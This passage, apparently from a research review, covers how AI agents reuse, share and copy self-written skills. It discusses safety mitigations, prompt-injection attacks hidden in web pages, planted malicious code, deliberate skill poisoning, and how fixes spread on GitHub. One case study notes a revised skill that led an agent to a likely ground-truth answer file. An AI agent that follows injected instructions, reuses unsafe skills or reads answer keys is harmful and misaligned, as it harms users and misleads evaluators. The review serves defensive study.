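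Liu and colleagues tried a simpler measure, a reminder to treat self-made tools, reused tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe. Across ten models, the reminder lowered the average rate of unsafe reuse from about 43% to 35%. Half of that drop came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from 56% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40%, and Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of only three cases.

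The same reminder worked far better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on downloaded projects with planted malicious code, where the model's failure rate fell from 86% to 3%. Perhaps a warning helps most when there is something suspicious to find, since an unintentional weakness looks like ordinary code.

Mao and colleagues built a more elaborate system called SafeEvolve. When a method writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe instructions and another deletes or narrows them without adding anything. When an agent searches the library, the system ranks skills by usefulness and risk. It retires a skill after two harmful uses or when its risk score is high enough. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. The table shows results for the new session on OpenClaw, averaged over AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

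| Mitigation | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness signals only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve did best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but it led to only slightly less actual harm than SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based protections for OpenClaw. Six of 150 tasks were harmful with SafeEvolve and seven with SecureClaw, and the agent completed many more tasks with SecureClaw. The retirement rule also depends on something recognising the harm when it happens, which can be difficult if the user got exactly what they asked for.

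Managing skills by usefulness alone cut harm by more than half (second row), which seems to contradict the argument about task success. But all of the improvement came from EvoSkill, where harm fell from 28% to zero. With AutoSkill, harm rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%.

### From one agent to many

In all these experiments with tools and skills, agents reused their own work. The new session in *Practice Makes Unsafe* comes closest to reuse by a different agent, because the agent had the skill files but no memory of the requests that led to them. It still used the same model and harness, though. Another agent might ignore the skill, fail to make it work or notice the problem.

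Sharing does give a weakness more chances to matter. If each user has a 5% chance of bringing a task that exposes it, one user will probably be fine. With 20 independent users, the chance that at least one of them runs into it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Time has a similar effect. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of deliberate poisoning, points out that a stored skill can be retrieved in later tasks and by later generations of agents.

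The risk of harm probably also depends on which agent reuses the skills. AutoSkill led to harm in 14.7% of new-session tasks on OpenClaw and 29.3% on Codex, though both agents ran the same model. Each agent had built its own library, so this comparison didn't test one agent using another's skills.

Liu and colleagues tested one kind of transfer between models, using instructions instead of code. OpenClaw agents keep their core behavioural instructions in a SOUL file, which they can edit. An agent running MiniMax-M2.1 spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrote its SOUL file during that time. The researchers gave the new file to agents running three other models and tested each with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attack success rate fell for all three models, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

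The borrowed file made the other agents more careful, probably because its author had spent two days on Moltbook reading about attacks. About a third of the site's 100 most popular posts were about security. An agent that had spent those two days elsewhere might have passed on something worse.

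## What does a group of agents gain by sharing?

A group of agents that shares its code covers more tasks without writing more code, and it can find out sooner where an entry fails. When one agent writes an entry, every other member can use it, and members with different work try it on inputs that the first agent never sees.

### Coverage and diminishing returns

Imagine that the group's work falls into 100 equally common types of task, and that each entry handles one type, picked at random. After *n* entries, the expected share of types with at least one entry is

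1 − 0.99^*n*.

An agent that writes ten entries alone covers about 10% of its work. If ten agents pool ten entries each, they share 100 entries and cover about 63%. Thirty such agents share 300 entries and cover about 95%, so the last twenty agents add much less coverage than the first ten.

The value of one more entry to the whole group eventually falls too, even though more agents can use it. Suppose every agent does one task of each type per week. In the group of ten, a new entry has a 37% chance of covering a type that nobody has covered yet. If it does, it helps with ten tasks a week, so the average is 3.7. In the group of thirty, the chance is only 5% and the average is 1.5. But a faulty entry that everyone adopts spoils ten tasks a week in the smaller group and thirty in the larger one.

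The model is too pessimistic in one way, because agents that checked the repository before writing could cover all 100 types with 100 entries. It also leaves out the chance that a second entry for the same type is better than the first. But some real tasks are more common than others, and agents tend to cover those early, so later entries add less.

Few studies have measured this curve. In *OptSkills* (2026), a system that distils its own skills for optimisation problems grew its library from 46 to 56 skills, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 60.40% to 62.04%. Accuracy on one of the five didn't change, and on another it rose, fell and rose again.

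The second gain is that varied use makes faults easier to find. A's own sessions with its date function all succeed, so A has no reason to look for a fault. Once B's sessions are in the same records, the pattern of failures with American suppliers makes the cause easy to find. If failures are detected and recorded, the 64% chance that at least one of 20 users runs into a rare weakness is also the group's chance of getting evidence about it.

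### How SkillClaw learns from many users

SkillClaw, the system that gave eight simulated users the same updated skills each morning, relies on this second gain. It records the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and errors, and the final answer. Ma and colleagues keep the whole sequence because most faults in skills are procedural. A badly formatted argument or a missing check can ruin a task without appearing in the answer.

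The system groups these records by skill, so one group could hold every user's sessions with the date function. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group. Ma and colleagues call the comparison within a group a "natural ablation", since the skill stays the same while the users, tasks and environments vary. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because these all vary at once.

The evolver, the agent that edits the skills, then decides whether to refine the skill, create a new one or make no change. It learns from successful sessions which parts to leave alone and from failed ones what to fix. Sessions without a skill are an obvious place to look for recurring procedures that deserve a new skill.

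The evolver's instructions are to prefer small edits and not to blame the skill for every failure. If a skill gives a service's correct address but the agent guessed a different one, the evolver should leave the skill unchanged. If agents keep opening a good skill for the wrong tasks, the evolver can rewrite only the description.

Nightly validation runs on users' idle machines and compares the old and new versions on both success and stability. A rejected revision remains stored as a candidate.

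### What the six-day test showed

The test used WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories, and Ma and colleagues report results for four of the categories. Agents wrote all the candidate revisions. Each category had six nights of validation.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Nights that accepted new skill text | Nights that only retested the same skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 1 | 3 |
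| Search & Retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 1 | 1 |
| Creative Synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 1 | 0 |
| Safety & Alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 3 | 1 |

Across the 24 nights in this table, the validator accepted new text on six, rejected it on 13, and had nothing new to test on five. A strict filter should reject a lot, so a low acceptance rate isn't a bad sign in itself. The timing of the gains is more of a problem.

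The Search & Retrieval score first rose to 30.00%, after the validator accepted a skill that checks whether a file exists before reading it. It rose again to 34.55% after the validator retested the same skills one night and got a higher score. The entire gain in Safety & Alignment also followed a retest. The validator had accepted new text on the three previous nights, but the score had stayed at 24%.

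Each daily figure is for the best set of skills so far, which is why Social Interaction stays at exactly 60.34% for five days. Keeping the best reading can make random variation look like progress. If each reading of an unchanged set had a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the best of six readings would be about 6.3 points too high on average. The results are reported without error margins, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is real.

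*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports a similar problem in SkillsBench. Zhang and Long examined a rule that used an agent's score without skills to decide whether to give it skills. The rule appeared to gain 2 to 3 points, but it appeared to gain 4 to 7 when they shuffled the labels that said which runs had used skills, so that no real effect could remain. They also found no task on which skills lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for the number of tasks. That casts doubt on whether curated skills lowered scores on the 13 SkillsBench tasks where they seemed to.

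The retests also weaken the claim that SkillClaw's shared skills never degrade. If the same skills can score 4.55 or 8 points higher when retested, the validator can accept a worse revision as a better one. A high score can also be misleading for other reasons. In one of the paper's case studies, a revised skill told the agent to look for useful files, which helped it find gt_boxes.json during an object-detection task. "GT" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may well have contained the correct answers.

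Even if all the gains are real, the test doesn't show that sharing caused them, because it has no comparison group of users who each revised their own skills privately, with the same total number of sessions and revisions. Ma and colleagues argue that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a one-off fix. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The only revision accepted in Social Interaction was to a skill called 03_task6, whose name suggests it was written for a single benchmark task, so the skill may owe little to varied use.

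A smaller test with three custom requests gives clearer evidence that revision works. One round of revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had been missing details of its environment, such as where to save the output. The score for extracting deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Writing down missing local facts clearly helps, but a single agent could do that on its own.

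### A test with and without sharing

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of sharing. Its agents improved by rewriting their own code, including their tools and workflows. In each round, the system picked two agents and pooled their records, which included earlier changes to their code and a failed attempt at a task, but no skill files. Both agents then revised themselves using the whole pool.

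The comparison method was modelled on a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent at a time revised itself using only its own records. Weng and colleagues ran this method for twice as many rounds so that both methods produced the same number of agents, and they used the same models at matching stages.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best without sharing | Best with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
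| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Of nine useful tool features traced through both populations, the best agent with sharing had eight and the best without sharing had five. Other agents in the population without sharing had discovered the remaining four, but in separate branches, so those features never reached the best agent. This makes it more believable that sharing caused the improvement.

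Sharing may not account for the whole gap. The sharing method chose pairs of parent agents partly for novelty, favouring those that solved an unusual mix of tasks, and this difference in selection could explain some of the gap. The results also don't show how much scores would vary between repeated runs. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, which makes repeats expensive.

Sharing also sped up repairs. When Weng and colleagues planted a bug in an agent and paired it with a healthy one, the repair took 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for an agent working alone. This was a favourable case, since the healthy partner came from the same original group.

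*SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is far larger, but its main experiment provides less evidence about sharing. The researchers collected over 600,000 candidate skills from the internet, automated generation and community contributions, and kept over 500,000 after filtering. They report 40% higher average rewards and 30% fewer steps in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. But the skills in that experiment were distilled from expert demonstrations for those particular benchmarks, so the results are good evidence for tailored skills and hardly any for pooling the work of many contributors. The gain also varied by model, from 28.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about six for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

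### Large libraries and unopened skills

Liang and colleagues also tested whether agents could find the skills they needed in a pool of more than 2,000 public ones. On average, eight models found the complete set for a task 18.83% of the time. A specialised search method found it 59.12% of the time, so the agents often missed skills that could be found.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They took 82 SkillsBench tasks, always installed the curated skills each task needed, and added irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models attempted every task three times.

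| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills that agents opened | Tasks solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% |

With no skills, the same models solved about 29% of the tasks. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills therefore removed more than half of the benefit of having the right ones.

The agents' usual mistake was to open no skill; they rarely opened the wrong one. They opened none in 9.3% of runs with no irrelevant skills and in 51.6% of runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller libraries. With ten or more skills installed, nearly all the loss came from agents that called no skill.

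Liu and colleagues found that when the models only had to choose from the list of 1,000 skills, without doing the task, they still picked 73.9% of the needed ones. On a subset of ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant descriptions with filler of about the same length raised the share of needed skills opened from 18.3% to 63.3%, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Agents seem to miss the right skill when they have to pick it out from many meaningful descriptions while also working on the task.

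Selecting skills in a separate step before the task helps a lot. With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, having a model shortlist up to five skills brought the success rate back to 51.6%. It also cut the input the agent had to read from about 1.95 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 500,000. But the selection step takes time, and it can leave out a skill that the agent needs partway through the task.

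Other studies also found losses, though they measured different things:

- *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) estimated that selection accuracy would fall to half its maximum at about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, so the exact numbers matter less than the decline.
- In *SkillCoach* (2026), irrelevant skills lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score from 98 to 78, although the right skills were still available.
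- *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which expanding small sets of helpful skills to 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 points. The experiment included only cases in which every original skill had helped, so a typical library would probably lose less.

Stronger models can hide the problem by completing tasks without opening the relevant skills. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The model worked out the missing procedures for itself, so someone who looked only at completed tasks would think the library was working well.

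This could cause trouble for a system like SkillClaw. If an agent overlooks a skill, its session goes into the group that used no skill, and the evolver searches that group for missing procedures. The evolver might then write a second version of the overlooked skill, which would make the library longer and the original even easier to miss. It sees the names of existing skills, but it could still write a duplicate under a different name.

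Duplicates are likely to build up as a collection grows. In the coverage model, 300 entries cover about 95 types of task, so about 205 repeat a type that already has an entry. Public collections are much bigger. Zhou and colleagues list platforms ranging from ClawHub, with over 40,000 skills, to SkillsMP, with over 700,000. SkillNet removes duplicates by comparing folder structures and digital fingerprints of the instruction files, but changing a single word in a file changes its fingerprint.

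Broken entries also accumulate. *SkillOps* (2026) simulated a library that grew from 200 to 2,000 skills while the share of degraded ones rose from 15% to 90%. Ordinary retrieval increasingly returned duplicates and broken skills. The paper's own system, which removes degraded skills before agents search, still succeeded on 80.5% of tasks and beat the next-best method by more than 31 points. Because size and quality changed together, the simulation can't show how much harm size does alone. Few real libraries are likely to be 90% degraded.

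### Why would anyone contribute?

Sharing can benefit the group without being worth the contributor's time. Suppose A needs an hour to clean up its date function, test it on other people's invoices and write a proper description. If that saves 20 other users 15 minutes each, the group saves five hours for one hour of work. A gets none of that time back, because it already has a function that suits its own invoices. It can also use everyone else's entries whether it contributes or not.

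An agent's labour may cost little, but somebody still has to pay for the tests and deal with any complaints. The easiest thing for an agent to contribute is code it already has, untested and vaguely described. Such contributions add entries to the repository without adding much to what the group can do.

SkillClaw avoids the problem by collecting sessions automatically, so users contribute just by working. But these records can contain whatever the users were working on, such as A's invoices, and a malicious user can add misleading evidence to them. A company might reasonably refuse to join for these reasons. None of these experiments tested whether people would choose to share. SkillClaw's users were simulated, and Weng and colleagues' agents shared because the system pooled their records.

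### When everyone has the same fault

Suppose 20 agents each need a function to read invoices from the same supplier, and any given function has a 5% chance of breaking when the supplier changes its layout. A layout change breaks one agent on average, whether the agents share a function or each write their own, but sharing makes them fail together. With one shared function, there is a 5% chance that all 20 break at once. If they use separate functions that fail independently, the chance that ten or more break at once is about one in 90 million.

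Separate functions wouldn't be very independent, because agents running the same model may well make the same mistake even if they never see each other's code. Still, a shared function removes whatever variety there was and makes second opinions less useful. If B asks another agent to confirm the date on an invoice and both use A's original function, both will read 3 April, so their agreement isn't evidence that the date is right.

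Weng and colleagues' results hint at this loss of variety. With sharing, the best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, the top three together drew on the same 17, and the top five drew on 18. Without sharing, the best agent drew on nine, but the top five together drew on 16, so their histories were more separate. A bad idea in the shared ancestry could have spread to many of the best agents at once, just as the good ideas did. Weng and colleagues didn't measure whether their agents failed on the same tasks.

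Central updates make a shared fault spread faster, but they also make it quicker to repair. SkillClaw can send a bad revision to every user overnight and the correction the following night, if somebody has noticed the problem. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone reviewing a lasting change to a skill must consider its effects beyond the run that prompted it, because the change can reach other users. They compared eight agent systems with a reference design for managing skills and found 15 places where a system fell short or its documentation left this unclear. Fourteen of these concerned recording what happened when a skill ran and using that evidence to revise it. Without those records, a group might not recognize that 20 machines have had the same failure.

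## How do skills and their later fixes spread?

Publicly shared skills spread mainly by copying, often many at a time, and most copies miss later fixes to their source. The best evidence comes from GitHub, where each software project has its own repository, which stores its files and their history. Anyone can copy a skill's folder into their own project without anyone else's approval.

### Half of all public skill files are copies

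*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin et al., 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers split the search by file size until they could retrieve every slice in full. GitHub's own estimate of the total had been about 349,000, less than a tenth of what they found. The files contain 1,877,981 distinct texts, so about half are byte-for-byte copies of another file. The true total is higher because the search leaves out private projects, inactive ones and most forks (copies of a repository that stay linked to the original on GitHub).

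Exact matching misses a copy if even one character has changed. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, therefore built a detector that compares two skills' metadata, instructions and code separately. It can recognise copies such as an adapted security-testing skill in which all 26 code blocks had been moved into separate files but the metadata still named the original author. Among 137,470 skills, exact matching found 20,016 redundant ones and the detector found 81,427. Two-thirds of the skills had at least one near-copy, and in 95.3% of the matching pairs the two skills had different authors.

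These matches are less certain than exact ones. In a test set where half of the 300 pairs were real clones, about 95% of the detector's matches were correct. But the full collection has 9.4 billion possible pairs, almost all of them unrelated. If the detector wrongly matched one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, it would produce about 945,000 wrong links, nearly as many as the 1.06 million it reported in total. The real error rate is probably much lower, since most unrelated skills are easy to tell apart, but the test set can't establish it.

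Exact copies make up half of the files in GitSkills but only 15% of the skills that Zhu and colleagues examined. The samples probably explain the difference, since GitSkills includes every file in every repository, even several copies inside one project, while Zhu and colleagues examined a much smaller, filtered collection.

Nobody knows what share of these skills agents wrote, and Destefanis and colleagues list this as an open question. Their dataset holds some clues because it keeps the names of bot accounts and of AI assistants credited as co-authors of a commit (a saved set of changes). Counting those would miss every skill that an agent wrote and a person committed under their own name without crediting the agent, and it could include skills in which an assistant only corrected the spelling. The findings on spread therefore cover human-written and agent-written skills together, and agent-written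 ones may spread differently.

### Working out who copied from whom

If two repositories hold the same skill, either may have copied it from the other, or both may have copied it from a third. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the change history of every SKILL.md file in GitSkills to work out the order in which copies appeared. Seddik found 1,612,846 distinct skills across 259,596 repositories. These numbers are lower than the dataset's totals, presumably because Seddik left out forks, files with invalid metadata and files older than the format.

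In this study, an adoption is one repository acquiring one skill. Its date is that of the first commit containing the skill or of the repository's creation, whichever is later. A repository can be newer than the commit when a project brings older history with it. The resulting network contains 2,193,119 dated adoptions.

Finding the source of an adoption is harder. Seddik treats different versions as the same skill if edits connect them, and then looks at commits that add ten or more skill files. If an earlier repository already held at least half of the commit's skills that existed elsewhere, Seddik counts that repository as the source. For example, if C's project adds 40 skills in one commit, 36 of them already exist elsewhere, and a catalogue already held 30 of those 36, then the catalogue is the source and 30 skills count as passing from it to C. All other adoptions, including any skill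 that arrives in a smaller commit, count as individual ones with no known source.

This rule shows how skills spread better than it shows who wrote them. It credits whoever held most of the batch, usually a catalogue, and often misses the source that an installation tool recorded. For a skill called web-design-guidelines, the network shows 972 adopters over 12 generations of copies.

Knowing the dates changes which repositories look important. Seddik ranked repositories by how many others appeared to have copied from them, first without dates and then counting only the skills that each repository held first. Only seven of the top 20 repositories in the first ranking were also in the top 20 of the second. The other 13 were mostly late adopters that happened to hold popular skills.

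### A few repositories supply almost all the copies

Most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. The rest mostly copy skills in batches, either bundles of 10 to 99 files or bulk copies of 100 or more, and adopt single skills much less often. Large collections also account for many of the skills in other samples. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) gathered 138,133 distinct skills from 20,556 repositories. One repository supplied 17,284 of them, about an eighth, while 47% of repositories supplied exactly one.

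Batch copying favours catalogues that people have already copied. Seddik modelled how a repository chooses the source of a bundle and estimated a coefficient of 1.64 on the logarithm of past copies. If the logarithm is natural, a source with twice as many past copies as an otherwise identical one is about three times as likely to be chosen (2^1.64 ≈ 3.1). Popularity helps an individual skill less, since its rate of new individual adoptions less than doubles when its number of adopters doubles.

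Onward copying is also extremely uneven. Seddik describes it with the negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists use for diseases that a few people pass on to many others. If each adoption leads to *m* further copies on average, the variance is

*m* + *m*²/*k*.

A smaller dispersion value *k* means that fewer adoptions account for more of the copying, and Seddik's estimate is *k* = 0.086. In this distribution, the share of adoptions that lead to no further copies is

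(1 + *m*/*k*)^(−*k*).

With an average of one further copy per adoption, about 80% of adoptions would lead to no further copies, compared with 37% if copies were distributed at random. The top 5% of adoptions would produce about two-thirds of all further copies. The true average must be below one, because every further copy is itself an adoption and many adoptions have no known source. The share with no further copies should therefore be even higher than 80%.

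GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, barely indicate which repositories others copy from. Seddik ranked repositories using data from before 1 April 2026, and ranking by past copies found the sources of 4.0 times as many later copies as ranking by stars did. Most of the top sources with no stars were ordinary projects, so a reviewer who looked only at well-known catalogues would miss them. People can also fake stars.

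### Most copies miss later changes

Suppose A had published its date function as a skill, and 20 projects had copied it before A corrected it. Seddik measured how far such changes usually spread.

One measure of how updates spread is whether all the repositories that hold exactly the same version of a skill in a given week move to the same next version. They do so in only 11.1% of changes. The test is strict, since A's correction would fail it even if 19 of the 20 projects adopted it. The odds that all the copies move together are 3.32 times higher when they belong to one owner. Of the groups that Seddik followed over time, only 4.0% ever changed together.

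A more lenient measure, which looks at each copy separately, finds that 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. Someone comparing files on a single day would find less than a third as many, because an updated copy looks the same as a fresh copy of the new version.

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result from a different sample in *From Registry to Repository*. They matched skills in ordinary software projects with skills on the skills.sh registry by name and text similarity, and found 2,462 software-engineering skills that the projects had reused. Three-quarters (1,841) were nearly identical to the original when the projects added them, and 1,295 of the 2,462 (53%) never changed afterwards. For 40.2% of those unchanged copies, the original had since changed, so the copy had missed at least one update. In another 689 cases, both the original and the copy had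 changed, and 62.3% of those copies had diverged from the original instead of taking the update.

Those counts imply that about 260 of the roughly 1,210 copies whose original had changed took the change, or 21%. The close match with Seddik's 20.9% is partly luck, because the definitions differ, but it makes it more believable that most copies don't take later changes.

Copied program files seem to receive fixes more often. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, traced 17,314 commits that had copied a file with a known vulnerability. They estimate that 47% to 84% of these copies later received the fix. The lower figure counts only copies that later matched the corrected file exactly. The upper figure also counts copies in which someone replaced the vulnerable version with anything else, whether or not that removed the vulnerability.

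People who copy skills aren't necessarily two to four times as careless as people who copy code, because the changes they miss may matter less. A known vulnerability usually comes with a public warning, and 80% of those with a severity score were rated high or critical. A later edit to a skill may only improve the wording, and ignoring it may do no harm. People who copy code have also had much more time to apply fixes. Where He and colleagues could observe a repair, the median delay was 640 days, about twice as long as the skill format had existed when Seddik studied it, so some of the skill copies may still catch up.

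### Why copies fall behind

A copied file has no link to its source unless somebody records one. A package manager, which installs a software project's libraries, keeps a list of them and their versions. Other tools can compare that list with new releases and security warnings, and propose updates. Copying a file doesn't add it to the list, so these tools don't check it. PointCloudLibrary, a collection of software for 3D data, went nearly nine years without a security patch for code it had copied from zlib, a compression library.

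Written records rarely identify where copied files came from. In a sample of 690,500 events in which a project copied files of any kind, He and colleagues could recover the origin in 4.3% and the exact version in 2.0%. A recorded origin helps only if someone checks it for later changes, and the material in copies with a recorded origin was barely fresher than in the rest.

Local edits make updates harder. If C replaces its edited copy with A's corrected function, it loses its own additions, so someone has to combine the two by hand. Adopters can also remove the information they would need to trace a skill back to its source. Gao and colleagues found that licences and authorship claims were the only content that people often deleted from registry skills.

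A call to a maintained original avoids these problems, since B gets the correction at its next run or update. Seddik therefore recommends that platforms distribute references to particular versions instead of copies. But references don't guarantee that anyone updates. He and his colleagues cite an earlier finding that 81.5% of software systems kept vulnerable dependencies, even though these were declared libraries that tools could detect. And if A abandons its function, B's call keeps returning the same wrong dates.

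Even a change that reaches every copy may not fix the problem. *How Agent Skills Evolve* examined 876 commits meant to make a skill more secure and ran two security scanners on the skill before and after each one. The number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the commits according to Cisco's scanner and 10.8% according to Snyk's. It rose after 12.5% according to Cisco's and 7.3% according to Snyk's, and otherwise stayed the same. Scanners miss some real improvements, so these results don't prove that most of the edits failed, but the measured success rate is poor.

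### How much do people adapt skills?

Gao and colleagues found that most reused skills stay close to the original, while Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* that people rarely adopt a published skill unchanged. The findings differ mostly because the studies kept different skills in their samples.

| Study | Skills examined | How often they changed |
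|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2,462 skills reused from skills.sh | 53% never changed after adoption |
| *How Agent Skills Evolve* | 84,200 skills with more than three commits | 58.5% had fewer than five later edits |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,126 sets of changes in forks of six popular collections | All changed, because the study kept only changed ones |

Wu and colleagues started with 67,264 forks. Before looking for adaptations, they removed the forks that showed no activity more than five minutes after their creation, which were about 90% of the total. Many of these inactive forks may be little more than bookmarks, so they aren't evidence of unmodified use. But a sample without them can't show that unmodified use is rare. It shows what people change when they change something, and Gao's registry sample is better for estimating how often people make changes.

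*How Agent Skills Evolve* covers 84,200 skills, all with more than three commits, so its sample overstates how much care a typical skill gets. Edits to these skills come in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one. The study suggests that skill authors adjust a skill quickly in early use and then mostly leave it alone.

In Wu and colleagues' sample, people most often changed a skill's metadata, usually its description. They also added steps, decision rules and prohibitions. Gao and colleagues found that instructions for handling failures changed much less often, in about 6% of the adapted skills they examined. If the original author got those instructions wrong, most adopters will inherit the mistake.

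A more serious disagreement concerns security. Wu and colleagues searched the lines that adapters had added for text suggesting things like network requests, access to passwords or dangerous commands, and found some in 18.6% of cases. They describe this as forks adding to a skill's risks. Seddik compared each adapted copy with the exact version it came from and found that most such lines replaced content of the same kind. A text comparison shows an edited line as a deletion and an addition, so changing the address in an existing network request can look like adding a new request.

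Seddik found that modified copies more often gain the ability to run commands than lose it. The increase came from switching to another version of the skill, as edits by the copies' owners added and removed capabilities about equally often. An update can therefore add capabilities along with a fix, so accepting it without reading it also carries a risk.

People sometimes adapt a skill too little when they copy it. About a third of copies between agent-specific folders now go from one agent to a different one, and the copied skills often name tools that only Claude Code has, so an agent without those tools has to improvise or fail. All 56 cases that Seddik checked by hand were real mismatches.

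### Reviewing the sources before skills spread

Since later fixes miss most copies, it makes sense to check the main sources before others copy from them. Seddik tested this on past data. A model used only data from before 1 April 2026 to estimate how likely each repository was to become a source, based on its number of skills, past copies, stars and age. Seddik then calculated how later adoptions would have changed if reviewers had removed every high-risk skill from the 100 highest-ranked repositories.

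This would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most-starred repositories. The model's advantage held when Seddik moved the cutoff to March or May, or used a broader definition of high risk. About a quarter of the prevented adoptions were indirect, meaning a repository would have copied the skill from another copy further down the chain.

Seddik flagged skills as "high-risk" if they include executable files, give an agent advance permission to use tools, or tell the agent to take risky actions. These features make a skill capable of harm, but a legitimate skill for deploying software may need all three, so 14.9% isn't the share of attacks that a review would stop. The calculation also assumes that reviewers remove every flagged skill, though real reviewers would leave most of the legitimate ones in place, and that nobody who would have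 copied a removed skill finds it elsewhere.

The comparison also counts repositories instead of hours of review. The model favours sources with many past copies, and these probably hold far more skills than the typical project with many stars, so reviewing 100 of them could take much longer. The model may not be necessary. Seddik advises ranking repositories by how often others already copy from them, which requires only the copy network.

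Reviewing 100 repositories would not have prevented most high-risk adoptions, whichever repositories were chosen. Even choosing them with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the high-risk adoptions involved new skills. Reviewers would have to keep rechecking the same sources, but they would have some time to act because a new skill typically reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week.

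## Can trust be calculated along a chain of reuse?

Anyone can calculate a trust score for a chain of reuse, but users rarely know two things the score depends on: whether the entries fail independently, and whether contributors who write good code are also good judges of others' code.

### When one program needs fifty entries

Suppose B's bookkeeping program calls fifty entries from a shared repository, and each works 99% of the time. If the program needs all of them and they fail independently, it works

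0.99^50 ≈ 61%

of the time. To work 95% of the time, it would need entries that are each about 99.9% reliable. By the earlier formula for runs of passes, it takes nearly 3,000 straight passes per entry to be 95% sure of that. A's function got into the repository after five.

Entries with a common ancestor don't fail independently. If all fifty contain copies of A's date function and fail only when it misreads a date, they all fail on the same invoices and the program works 99% of the time. Without knowing how the failures overlap, B can only say that the program's success rate is between 50% (if no two entries ever fail together) and 99%.

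A shared fault therefore does less damage than independent faults would to a program that needs every entry to work, but more to a program that uses entries to check each other. If three independent date readers are each 99% reliable, two or more fail together, and a majority vote can go wrong, about three times in 10,000. If all three descend from A's function, the vote fails once in 100.

B can't tell which situation it is in from a list of dependencies, because the list doesn't show that C copied A's function or that D imitated it. Their versions therefore look like independent evidence.

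### B's code and B's judgement

Reliance passes along a chain of calls automatically, but good reasons for relying on something don't.

If D has used B's own functions for months without trouble, it has good evidence about B's programming but weak evidence about how B chooses others' code. B might program carefully and still install anything that passes five tests. Before trusting B's recommendation of C's function, D should check how B's earlier recommendations turned out. Even if B judges code well, it tested C's function on its own invoices and in its own harness, so the recommendation may not hold for D.

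*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record of reliability, from trust, a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still not be reliable enough for a high-stakes task, and it may have earned that reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The paper therefore suggests replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work.

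### A trust score for skills

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a single trust score anyway. The score is part of a security tool called SkillFortify and applies to skills written by people or agents. A skill's own score is the weighted average of four signals, each between 0 and 1. The table gives a worked example.

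| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who published the skill, and whether they signed it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Behaviour | What an automatic analysis of the skill found | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Community | Use, age, reviews and reported problems | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| History | Past vulnerabilities and incidents | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Own score | | | | 0.87 |

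The effective score also takes account of everything the skill depends on, directly or indirectly:

effective trust = own score × lowest score among all dependencies.

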